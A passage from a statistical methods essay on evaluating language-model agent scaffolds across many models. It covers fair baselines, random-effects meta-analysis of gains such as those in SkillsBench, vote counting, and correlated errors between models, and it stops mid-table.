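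The critic scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. This drop isn't visible in the pooled figure, and missing options can't explain it. Gringras then varied the instructions for reviewing answers. Strong warnings about bias lowered all six models' accuracy by 2.3 to 22.0 points on a sample of the bias questions, partly because the models more often answered that the passage did not contain the answer.

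### Failures that count on one side only

Scoring errors can also create a false gain or loss. While testing some commercial-style agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point difference in factual recall that came from a faulty text-matching rule. He discovered the fault by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

Smaller faults are harder to notice. The scoring program couldn't read 1.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers when the model was called directly and 3.4% when it used ReAct. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on these questions by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

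Turn limits and crashes can also affect some scaffolds more than others. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands-SDK after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no such limit, and between 12% and 29% of its runs went past 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave agents a different version of Node from the one the grader used. The grader crashed in 13 runs after an agent had rebuilt part of the project with the harness's version. A researcher can check for such problems by listing failures separately for each condition and reporting the gain both with failed runs counted as wrong and with them left out.

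### Fairer comparisons

A baseline should get as much tuning as the scaffold on the same development tasks, with a similar number of prompt versions tried for each. It should also be allowed to use as much compute as the scaffold. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) reran three competing systems with enough extra steps to use at least as many tokens as its own method. It left two simple baselines unscaled because they had no comparable way to use more compute, although each could have generated several ideas and had the model pick one.

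According to *PACE*, showing that a scaffold helps requires a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resource as the scaffold, while a baseline that uses the same amount or less is enough to show that it doesn't help. Choi and colleagues' vote meets the second condition because it used only the first round of the debate. The resource has to be named because methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in cost, waiting time or tool use.

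When each method has settings that change its cost, plotting accuracy against cost shows more than a single comparison. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* buys *C*/*c* attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*)

Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time for $1, and a single model call solves it 20% of the time for $0.10. Ten calls would also cost $1 and would solve it at least once 89% of the time. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared agents with repeated single calls in this way and found that repeated calls usually gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost. The calculation assumes independent attempts and some way to recognise a correct answer, such as a set of tests. Repetition also can't help with a task the model never solves.

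Voting needs answers that can be compared, and it may be a weak baseline for strong models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that extra votes soon stop helping modern models and sometimes hurt. For those models, longer reasoning or a better prompt may be a stronger baseline.

Researchers can learn which part of a scaffold produces the gain by removing one component at a time. Mirzaei tested a scaffold that samples eight answers and asks the model to choose the best. Replacing the model's choice with a vote over the same eight answers raised the smallest model's accuracy by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two mathematics sets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had one agent play every role in workflows that normally use several copies of the same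 model. The single agent performed about as well, so the separate agents weren't the source of the gain.

Researchers can also replace a component with a dummy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a debate scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, and a version whose agents read messages about unrelated questions scored 55.0%. Most of the debate's performance therefore didn't depend on what the agents told each other. A similar control for SkillsBench would give agents a folder of skills for the wrong task.

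Removing one component at a time can give misleading results when components interact. If two checking steps catch the same errors, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it. In more than 18,000 runs on scientific tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that a larger budget mainly helped agents that had enough information or a strong enough model, and could hurt the others. Components may also work against each other. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which tools raised the score by 3.3 points, long-term memory by 5.6, and middleware (code that runs between model calls) by 2.2, while a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3.

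### Comparing whole packages

Users usually choose a whole product, with its tools, limits and prompts already in place, rather than a single part such as a planning step or a memory system. Vats and Golev give this as a reason to leave each harness's own controls unchanged. The argument is reasonable, because someone deciding between Goose and OpenCode needs to know how each performs as shipped.

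The report should then present the result as a comparison of packages, and describe each package and its cost. *WorldAuditBench* (2026) runs nearly every model in its maker's own harness and states that each comparison covers a model together with its harness. Those results can help a buyer, but they can't show how much the harness contributed, because model and harness change together. A package comparison also needs a realistic alternative, since beating a bare model matters little to users who already have a good agent.

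Gringras's map-reduce result is useful in both ways. Anyone running these models in that exact pipeline would get the lower scores on his benchmarks, whatever the cause. A developer deciding how to fix the pipeline would need the second experiment, in which passing the answer options to the workers recovered most of the loss for three of the five models.

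## Combining gains from different models

Even with a fair baseline, an experiment on 18 configurations produces 18 gains. Most readers want one summary, so papers usually report the average. How well the average predicts the gain on a new model depends on whether the scaffold's true effect is the same for every model. The methods for working this out come from medicine, where a meta-analysis combines separate trials of one treatment. In a multi-model experiment, each model takes the place of a trial.

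### Assuming one true gain

The fixed-effect average assumes that every model has the same true gain, so that measured gains differ only through sampling error. It gives more weight to the gains with smaller standard errors. If *d*<sub>i</sub> is the measured gain of model *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the square of its standard error, the formulas are

weight: *w*<sub>i</sub> = 1 / *v*<sub>i</sub>

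average: *m* = Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

standard error of the average: 1 / √Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>

Li and colleagues publish no standard errors for the gains. The rough formula, which ignores the pairing, estimates standard errors between 3.4 and 4.4 points. With these, the fixed-effect average gain is 16.3 points, with a 95% interval from 14.4 to 18.2.

This average gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the largest weight, 8.4%, compared with 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Flash Lite gets that weight only because its success rate is near zero, where rates vary less from run to run.

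The larger problem is the interval. It reflects sampling error alone, so with 100 times as many tasks it would shrink to about ±0.2 points, even if some configurations truly gained 5 points and others 25. It would then be a very precise estimate of a gain that all models share, when no such gain exists. (For someone who cares only about the average of these 18 configurations, leaving out the differences between them is correct, though the plain mean answers that question better than a weighted one.)

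A standard check is Cochran's *Q*, which adds up the squared distances from the fixed-effect average, each multiplied by its weight:

*Q* = Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>(*d*<sub>i</sub> − *m*)²

If all *k* models had the same true gain, *Q* would average *k* − 1, which is 17 here. The SkillsBench gains give a *Q* of 41.4, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand experiments.

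A common effect can hide large variation. In a comparison by Sälevä and colleagues on a multilingual question-answering test, the difference between two language models ranged from 20.4 points in favor of one model in Hindi to 6.4 points in favor of the other in German. Each difference was uncertain by less than 2 points, so the average over languages did not describe the result in either language.

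### Letting the true gains differ

Random-effects meta-analysis drops the assumption of a shared gain. It treats each measured gain as the sum of two parts:

measured gain of model *i* = true gain of model *i* + sampling error

true gain of model *i* = μ + deviation of model *i*

Here μ is the mean true gain over all models of the kind tested. The deviations from μ follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ (tau), the between-model standard deviation. The calculation has five steps.

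1. Compute the fixed-effect weights, the fixed-effect average and *Q*.
2. Estimate τ² from the part of *Q* that sampling error doesn't explain: τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w*<sub>i</sub> − Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>² / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>). If the result is negative, set it to zero.
3. Give each model a new weight, *w*\*<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (*v*<sub>i</sub> + τ²).
4. Estimate μ as Σ*w*\*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*\*<sub>i</sub>, and find its standard error, SE.
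5. Calculate the prediction interval, μ ± *t*√(τ² + SE²).

Step 2 uses the DerSimonian–Laird formula, the best known of several estimators. In step 5, *t* is a multiplier from the *t* distribution. For 18 models, it is 2.11.

The confidence interval for the average gain μ narrows towards zero width as we add models to the experiment. The prediction interval for the next model's gain can't become narrower than about two τ to either side of the mean, because that model will have its own deviation however well we know the average.

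For SkillsBench, these steps give τ = 5.0 points and μ = 16.5 points. The weights are now nearly equal, at 6.5% for Flash Lite and 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, because τ² is larger than any model's sampling variance. The confidence interval for the mean runs from 13.4 to 19.7 points and the prediction interval from 5.6 to 27.4.

### The answer for different standard errors

These results depend on rough standard errors, and their effect is easiest to see if every gain is assumed to have the same one. The estimate of μ is then the plain mean, 16.6 points, and the estimate of τ² is the variance of the gains minus the squared standard error. The standard deviation of the 18 gains is 6.2 points, so a standard error of 4 gives τ = √(6.2² − 4²), or about 4.8.

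The table uses five assumed standard errors, none of which comes from the SkillsBench paper. *I*² is the percentage of the variation between gains that reflects real differences.

| Assumed standard error of each gain (points) | τ (points) | *I*² | Prediction interval for a new model's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 90% | 3.8 to 29.4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 77% | 4.7 to 28.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 59% | 6.1 to 27.1 |
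| 5 | 3.7 | 35% | 8.2 to 25.0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 7% | 12.0 to 21.2 |

The standard error is likely 3 or 4 points, since run-to-run noise alone gives about 3 and the rough formula gives about 4. If it is 4, about one new model in ten would have a true gain of less than 10 points.

The confidence interval for the mean is 13.5 to 19.7 points in every row, because it depends only on the spread of the measured gains. For the same reason, the interval for a new model's *measured* gain is 3.1 to 30.1 points in every row, if the new model has as many runs as the others. It is wider than the interval for its true gain because the new measurement has its own sampling error.

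The conclusion barely changes if we count each model once, using only its gain in OpenHands. Again with a standard error of 4, the mean gain is 15.7 points, with a confidence interval of 12.2 to 19.3 and a prediction interval of 4.6 to 26.9.

### Why *I*² is not the size of the differences

Papers often report *I*² as if a high value meant that effects differ a lot. Its formula is

*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

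or, when all standard errors are equal, τ² / (τ² + squared standard error). The second form shows the difficulty. *I*² compares the real differences with the noise, so it changes when the noise does.

*I*² changes with the number of tasks even when the models differ by the same amount. If τ is 4.8 points and the standard error is 4, *I*² is 59%. With four times as many tasks, the standard error would fall to 2 and *I*² would rise to 85%. With a quarter as many, *I*² would fall to 26%.

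*I*² can be low just because the benchmark is small, and it can be high on a large benchmark even when the models' true gains differ by too little to matter. τ, the standard deviation of the true gains across models, is in percentage points. If τ is 4.8, about two thirds of models have true gains within 4.8 points of the mean.

### When there are only a few models

Most papers on scaffolds test far fewer than 18 configurations, so their estimates of τ are poor. Even with the 18 in SkillsBench, the estimate is uncertain. With a standard error of 4, the 95% interval for τ runs from 2.4 to 8.4 points.

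Suppose Li and colleagues had tested only the three models in their makers' own harnesses, which gained 19.7, 18.2 and 24.8 points. The variance of these gains is 12, less than the 16 expected from a standard error of 4 alone, so the estimate of τ is zero. A paper with these results could report "no evidence of heterogeneity" and a gain of 20.9 points, with an interval of 16.4 to 25.4. Eight of the other 15 gains measured in the benchmark fall outside that interval.

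The usual remedy for the interval around the mean is the Hartung–Knapp correction. It calculates the standard error from how far the gains actually lie from the mean:

SE² = Σ*w*\*<sub>i</sub>(*d*<sub>i</sub> − μ)² / [(*k* − 1) Σ*w*\*<sub>i</sub>]

It also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the *t* distribution, which is 4.30 for three models, 2.78 for five and 2.11 for 18. If all standard errors are equal, the corrected standard error is the standard deviation of the gains divided by √*k*. For the three models, the correction gives an interval of 12.3 to 29.5 points, nearly twice as wide as before. The SkillsBench intervals above already use this correction.

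When gains lie unusually close together, as these do, the corrected standard error can be smaller than the uncorrected one. A common precaution is to use the larger of the two, which here widens the interval to 11.0–30.8. A prediction interval from three models is close to useless. Some textbooks calculate it with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom instead of *k* − 1, which raises the multiplier to 12.7.

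Bayesian methods handle a small number of models by starting from a prior, a stated range of plausible values for τ. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models grade short written answers, gives each model, study and training method its own random effect. It then refits its most detailed statistical model in Bayesian form because, with few studies, the ordinary fit can estimate a between-group spread as zero and make the results look more certain than they are. The prior prevents this, but with three or four models the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so a careful analyst reports results under several priors.

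### Models that share the same tasks

Medical trials usually enrol different patients, whereas the models in a benchmark are all tested on the same tasks. This matters if the result is meant to hold for other tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many tasks suited to the scaffold, those tasks raise every model's gain, as an unfair baseline would. An interval based on the spread of the gains doesn't account for this error.

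In the published SkillsBench results, the ten tasks that benefited most gained 67 points on average, and every other task had a gain between −7.4 and 55.6. The standard deviation of the gain across tasks is therefore between 19 and 33 points. With 87 tasks, variation among tasks gives the mean gain a standard error of 2.0 to 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 from variation among models. A standard error that covers both new tasks and new models is between 2.0 and 3.8 points. The interval around the mean gain of 16.6 would then extend 4 to 7.5 points to either side instead of 3.

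Shared tasks also affect which standard error to use when estimating τ. An error that moves all models together doesn't add to the differences between them, so subtracting it would make τ too small. For predictions about the same 87 tasks, only run-to-run noise should be subtracted, which favours the row for 3 points in the table.

One solution is to resample whole tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this when pooling a difference between two harness conditions over several models. It draws 5,000 bootstrap samples of tasks and keeps every model's results on a chosen task together, so that the calculation includes errors shared between models. It then recalculates the result with each model removed in turn, to check whether a single model drives it.

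Resampling tasks estimates how much the combined gain would vary with a different set of tasks, but it keeps the same models. Removing one model at a time can reveal whether any single model strongly affects the combined gain, but it doesn't estimate how much the scaffold would help an untested model.

### Comparison with a later study

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) partly tests these intervals. The study ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with and without the benchmark's own skills, using three models in each of three harnesses and three runs per task and condition. Scores were higher with the skills in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points.

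| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +11.9 | +17.2 | +19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +10.3 | +14.6 | +11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +4.6 | +13.8 | +11.1 |

Eight of the nine gains fall inside the prediction interval of 6 to 27 points, and the ninth, for Qwen3.5-27B in Codex, is 4.6 points. Because these are measured gains, it is fairer to compare them with the wider interval of 3 to 30 points, which contains all nine.

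The intervals predicted the centre less well. The nine gains have a mean of 12.8, and seven of them are below the SkillsBench mean of 16.6. Differences between the studies could explain this. Cheng and colleagues used two harnesses that Li and colleagues had not, and told agents explicitly to use the skills. They also counted partly correct results as failures, but that can't explain much of the difference, because in Li and colleagues' data the share of fully solved runs rose by 16.4 points, almost as much as the average score did.

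GPT-5.5 in Codex, the only configuration in both studies, gained 19.7 points in the earlier study and 11.9 in the later one. If each gain has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between them is 1.4 times its own standard error, which could easily arise by chance.

The study is a weaker test of prediction for new models than its nine results suggest, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were already in the SkillsBench table and only Qwen3.5-27B was new.

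Cheng and colleagues also report that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Much of this could be noise, since each comparison rests on three runs per condition. If all nine configurations solved a task half the time, with or without skills, there would still be a 95% chance that at least one would appear to gain and at least one to lose. The results therefore don't show that the skills truly had opposite effects on all 32 tasks.

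Some reversals are real. On a task about scheduling exams, the skills recommended integer programming, a demanding optimisation method. DeepSeek in Codex solved the task in all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The run records show it struggling to debug its solver, while GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method and succeeded. The same task had one of the two largest average losses in Li and colleagues' results, which supports this explanation.

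### One model of every run

The calculations so far have two stages. They first reduce each configuration to a gain and a standard error, then combine the gains. A mixed-effects logistic model does both at once, using the result of every run. For a run by model *m* on task *t*, it assumes

log odds of success = α + *a*<sub>m</sub> + *c*<sub>t</sub> + *s* × (β + *b*<sub>m</sub> + *g*<sub>t</sub>)

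where *s* is 1 with the scaffold and 0 without it. The terms *a*<sub>m</sub> and *c*<sub>t</sub> describe how able the model is and how easy the task is. β is the typical effect of the scaffold, and *b*<sub>m</sub> and *g*<sub>t</sub> are the amounts by which that effect differs for this model and this task. All four terms that vary by model or task are random effects, meaning that they follow bell curves whose widths the analysis estimates. The standard deviation of the *b*<sub>m</sub> values is τ again, now on the scale of log odds.

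This approach estimates from the raw results how noisy each model is, so it doesn't need an assumed standard error. It accounts for shared tasks and for the pairing between conditions. It also shrinks extreme estimates towards the average, which corrects much of the winner's curse. Starace's analysis of GAIA instead estimated a separate scaffold effect for each of five models, so it could show that the effects differed but couldn't predict the effect for a sixth.

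Pooling helps when a task has no successes in one condition. In SkillsBench, four of the ten tasks that benefited most had a success rate of 0% without skills, so the odds ratio for each is infinite. Random effects keep the estimates finite by drawing on the other tasks. But the assumption that *g*<sub>t</sub> is normally distributed may not hold with such tasks, since a normal distribution doesn't fit a few very large effects among many small ones well.

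A pass/fail statistical model also can't use the partial credit that about 5% of SkillsBench runs received. The analyst could count these scores as failures, which slightly changes what "success" means, or choose a model for ordered or fractional scores.

The main trap is misreading β, which gives the odds ratio for one model on one task. This is usually larger than the odds ratio between average success rates. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, with baselines of 10% and 90%, and a scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 4 on both. The success rates become 31% and 97%, so the average rises from 50% to 64%, an odds ratio of 1.8. If one study reports the 4 and another reports the 1.8, the first scaffold will look much better even if the two have the same effect. It is safer to use the fitted model to predict success rates with and without the scaffold, average them over the tasks, and report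 the difference in percentage points.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has promoted this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework of multilevel Bayesian models for test results, in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. The institute's software of the same name fits such models to logs from Inspect, its testing program.

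In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers together gives 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead estimates overall performance as halfway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. The same choice arises in a scaffold study when some models have more runs than others, because pooling the runs would let the most heavily tested model dominate the result.

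The prior in this example puts 95% probability on the standard deviation between domains being below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two domains are 1.8 apart. Two groups are too few for the data to completely outweigh this prior, so the estimated spread depends on both. The same would happen with two or three models.

Luettgau and colleagues' framework also includes a rule that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model tested on a handful of questions has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so researchers who follow the rule can call two models equal when they have too little data to tell them apart.

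*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, the Bayesian estimates of how reasoning effort affects scores were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability is useful, but it doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also produces it.

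### A meta-analysis of nine test settings

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) used a hierarchical meta-analysis to check whether a method for ending language model tests early changed the scores. The method stops a test once the estimated score is precise enough. In nine settings, which varied the type of scoring and the level of performance, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs.

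For each setting, he calculated the difference between the full score and the early score, with its standard error, and fitted the random-effects model described above to these differences. He used priors that favored small effects and checked three alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean difference was 0.0003, with a 97% interval of −0.002 to 0.003, and τ was about 0.001. He had decided that differences below 0.02 were negligible, so stopping early made no practical difference on average.

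The results for individual settings need more careful interpretation. When the nine settings were analysed separately, six met the standard for a negligible difference and three were inconclusive. After pooling, all nine met it. Pilditch attributes the change to shrinkage, which moves the most uncertain estimates furthest.

That explains two of the three settings, which used right-or-wrong scoring and had wide intervals. The third used a rubric from 0 to 10, and Pilditch originally allowed a difference of 0.10 rubric points. The pooled analysis allowed 0.02 on the common scale. He describes this as stricter, but it equals 0.20 rubric points. The setting had already passed at 0.20 without pooling in his sensitivity check, so the wider margin alone was enough for it to pass.

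The third setting also had a known reason to differ from the others, because its stopping rule tracked the most common score while the comparison used the mean. Shrinkage assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes one setting from the others. In a scaffold study, the same objection would apply to a model whose maker trained it on the scaffold's format.

### What counts as a comparable model

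A prediction interval for "a new comparable model" assumes that the tested models and the new one are random draws from the same population. In practice, researchers test models that are popular, affordable and available at the time of the experiment. Calculating the interval doesn't test the assumption.

Qwen3.5-27B is too weak for its gains to be combined with those of the 18 tested configurations, even though its gains fell within the range of measured results. Its success rates without skills were 2% in Codex, 3% in OpenClaw and 13% in OpenCode, all below the lowest baseline in SkillsBench, 16%.

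Combining gains in percentage points can also produce impossible predictions for strong models, since a model that already solves 90% of the tasks can't gain 27 points. Repeating the SkillsBench calculation with odds ratios avoids this problem. The prediction interval for the true odds ratio is about 1.4 to 3.0, which corresponds to a gain of about 3 to 6 points for a model that starts at 90%, and 8 to 22 points for one that starts at 60%.

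Using the odds ratio doesn't fix predictions for very weak models, however. Qwen3.5-27B in OpenClaw rose from 3.45% to 17.24%, an odds ratio of 5.8, which is almost twice the top of that interval, though its gain of 13.8 points was ordinary. Odds ratios and percentage-point gains agree fairly well for baselines between 16% and 52%, like those in the SkillsBench table, but diverge outside that range, where there are no results to show which is more reliable.

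## Counting the models that improve

Many papers report a count instead of an average, such as "improves 9 of 10 models". Reviewers of medical trials call this vote counting, because every result gets one vote whatever its size. One advantage of a count over an average is that it doesn't depend on the choice of scale, since a model that gains in percentage points also gains in odds.

### What a count leaves out

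If a scaffold adds half a point to nine models and takes 20 points from the tenth, it "improves 9 of 10 models", but the average score falls by 1.55 points.

Some authors try to allow for noise by counting only the statistically significant gains, but this can hide a real effect. Suppose a scaffold truly adds 5 points to each of ten models, and each measured gain has a standard error of 4.5 points. Each model then has about a 20% chance of showing a significant gain, so a typical paper would report that the scaffold helped two of the ten models. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten gains has a standard error of 1.4 points and would nearly always be significant.

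Testing more models doesn't help. In this example, the chance that most models show a significant gain is 0.6% with ten models and practically zero with 50. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, cite a general result by Hedges and Vevea. The power of counting significant results tends to zero as the number of studies grows, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate.

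The textbook page *Why vote-counting is bad* describes three studies whose estimates all lie between −0.3 and −0.4 standard deviations. Only the first is significant, although the third found a larger effect. A vote count would make the evidence look inconsistent, even though the three estimates agree closely.

McKenzie and Brennan therefore call counts based on significance unacceptable. They accept counts based on direction alone when nothing better is available, and they warn that phrases such as "most studies found" are often unacknowledged vote counts.

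### The Humains-Junior table

*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested a scaffold that tells a model to compare what it knows with a supplied document before answering. It used FACTS Grounding, in which three models judge whether each answer sticks to the document. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models tested. Four large models answered the first 100 questions with and without the scaffold. The last column gives a rough 95% interval from the unpaired formula.

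| Model | Baseline (%) | With scaffold (%) | Gain (points) | Authors' label | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 93.3 | +5.0 | Effective | −3 to +13 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 85.3 | +11.8 | Effective | +1 to +23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.6 | Effective | −8 to +14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 74.0 | −0.3 | Ineffective | −12 to +12 |

From this table, Yaron and colleagues report a "75% success rate". But they label each result "effective" or "ineffective" by the sign of the gain, and a scaffold with no effect would raise at least three scores out of four 31% of the time. The +2.6 labeled "effective" is not statistically distinguishable from zero, or from the −0.3 labeled "ineffective".

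Pairing the answers question by question would narrow the intervals, but probably not enough. The 2.6 points come from eight extra favourable verdicts out of 300. Even if the scaffold gained one verdict on each of eight questions and changed nothing else, an exact paired test would give *p* = 0.008, but Yaron and colleagues report *p* < 0.001. They also report that a 3.5-point gain on 500 questions by a small model, Phi-3.5, was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

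GPT-4o's gain is the clearest, but its 73.5% baseline may come from a larger set of questions. Every other score in the table corresponds to a whole number of verdicts out of 300, while 73.5% would require 220.5. It matches the 73.53% that GPT-4o scored on the first 500 questions. Yaron and colleagues state that the baseline comes from the same 100 questions, and an average over several runs could explain the fraction. If it came from the larger set, the gain would reflect both the scaffold and the change of questions.

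The same scaffold on GPT-4o-mini shows how easily a sign can flip:

| Questions used | Gain for GPT-4o-mini (points) |
|---|---|
| First 10 | +3.3 |
| First 20 | −6.6 |
| First 50 | +10.0 |
| First 100 | −5.0 |

If the first 50 answers stayed the same in the last row, the gain on the other 50 questions must have been −20 points. Yaron and colleagues describe the final −5.0 as "severe degradation" and attribute it to the model's weak instruction-following, but a difference of this size on 100 questions is also within the noise. Because they classed GPT-4o-mini as a small model, they left it out of the 75%. Including it would lower the rate to 60%.

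### The sign test

The number of models that improve can be used in a simple test. If the scaffold has no effect, each model's score is as likely to fall as to rise, so the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.02), while an 8 to 2 split gives *p* = 0.11 and a 7 to 3 split gives *p* = 0.34. With ten models, at least nine have to improve for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

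A count should also come with an interval. If 9 of 10 models improve, the Wilson interval for the share that improve runs from 60% to 98%. openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* quotes Cochrane's example wording for reporting a vote count, which gives the count (10 of 12 studies), the percentage with its interval (83%, 55% to 95%) and the *p*-value (0.039).

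The sign test wastes information when the sizes of the gains are known. In the example with a true gain of 5 points for every model, it would detect the effect about 61% of the time, compared with 94% for a test of the average gain. The sign test also can't detect an unfair baseline, which shifts every model's measured gain in the same direction.

The larger problem is that coin tosses are independent and language models are not.

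### Why ten models may carry the information of three

Models tested on one benchmark share its tasks. Many learned from overlapping collections of text, some share a developer, and some are versions of one another. All of this can make their gains rise and fall together. If *k* gains have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

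independent gains. With ten models and a correlation of 0.3, this is 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Adding models helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

Correlated errors also make the sign test unreliable. If a scaffold has no effect and the errors in the ten measured gains are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, at least nine of the ten gains will have the same sign about 21% of the time, compared with about 2% if the errors were independent.

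Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The last four models added to the panel together raised the effective number of votes by only 0.2.

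Other measurements vary with the task and the models:

- For 15 models from nine developers, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a mean error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. It was slightly higher between models from the same developer.
- In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. The mean correlation was 0.25 for their written answers. When the researchers instead read the judgements from the models' internal activity, it was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.
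- Three models forecasting the outcomes of 568 questions had errors that correlated at 0.77 on average, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

Models that fail together also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

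The average correlation between models can underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.5 times fewer shared failures. Unanimous results may therefore be weaker evidence than the effective number implies.

All of these studies measured errors in answers, but a scaffold paper needs the correlation between models' gains, which can differ from the correlation between their errors. A task that is hard for every model lowers both the baseline and the scaffolded score, so its difficulty partly cancels out in the gain. But if a scaffold supplies a fact that most models lack, it will help most of them on the same task, so their gains will be correlated.

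The correlation of 0.3 in the example is an assumption, but SkillsBench gives a rough range. For new tasks of the same kind, the mean gain over its 18 configurations has a standard error of 2.0 to 3.5 points, compared with about 4 points for a single configuration's gain. The ratio of the squared standard errors implies that the 18 configurations are equivalent to between 1.3 and 4 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.75 and 0.2. This range applies only to predictions about other tasks. In a rerun of the same 87 tasks, the remaining errors would come from run-to-run chance, which is largely independent between models.

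### Grouping related models

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Closely related species inherit many traits from a common ancestor, so 40 species descended from two recent ancestors may provide little more evidence than two species. Joseph Felsenstein pointed this out in 1985 and proposed comparing each species with its nearest relative. The differences within such pairs arose after the two lines split, so they can count as separate evidence.

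The method requires a family tree of the models, which developers rarely publish. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated a connection between them.

A multilevel model uses whatever groups are known. It extends the random-effects model by splitting each model's deviation from the mean into two parts:

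true gain = μ + deviation of the company + deviation of the model

Suppose the gain from a scaffold varies between companies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between models within a company with a standard deviation of 3. Ten models from ten companies then give a standard error of 1.6 points for the mean gain, before sampling noise. Ten models split evenly between two companies give 3.0 points, because two companies provide little information about how companies vary.

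Robust variance estimation doesn't require the analyst to specify how strongly the gains are correlated. It uses the clustered standard error, grouping by company instead of by family of related tasks. The method becomes unreliable with few groups, even with small-sample corrections, and most scaffold papers cover fewer than ten companies.

Grouping the 18 SkillsBench gains by company barely changes the standard error of their mean, from 1.5 points to 1.4. Gains weren't alike within a company, since the four Google rows range from 4.1 to 24.8 points. Weighting the companies equally matters more. It raises the mean gain from 16.6 to 18.4 points, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the three lowest averages of the eight companies and account for 11 of the 18 rows.

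### At least how many models gain

A partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008, turns a set of *p*-values into a defensible count. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to language processing to count the datasets on which one method beats another, and the same test can count the models that a scaffold improves.

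To test whether at least *u* of *n* models gain, sort the *p*-values and multiply the *u*-th smallest by *n* − *u* + 1. Starting from *u* = 1, continue until a product exceeds 0.05. With six models the calculation might look like this:

| *u* | *u*-th smallest *p*-value | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
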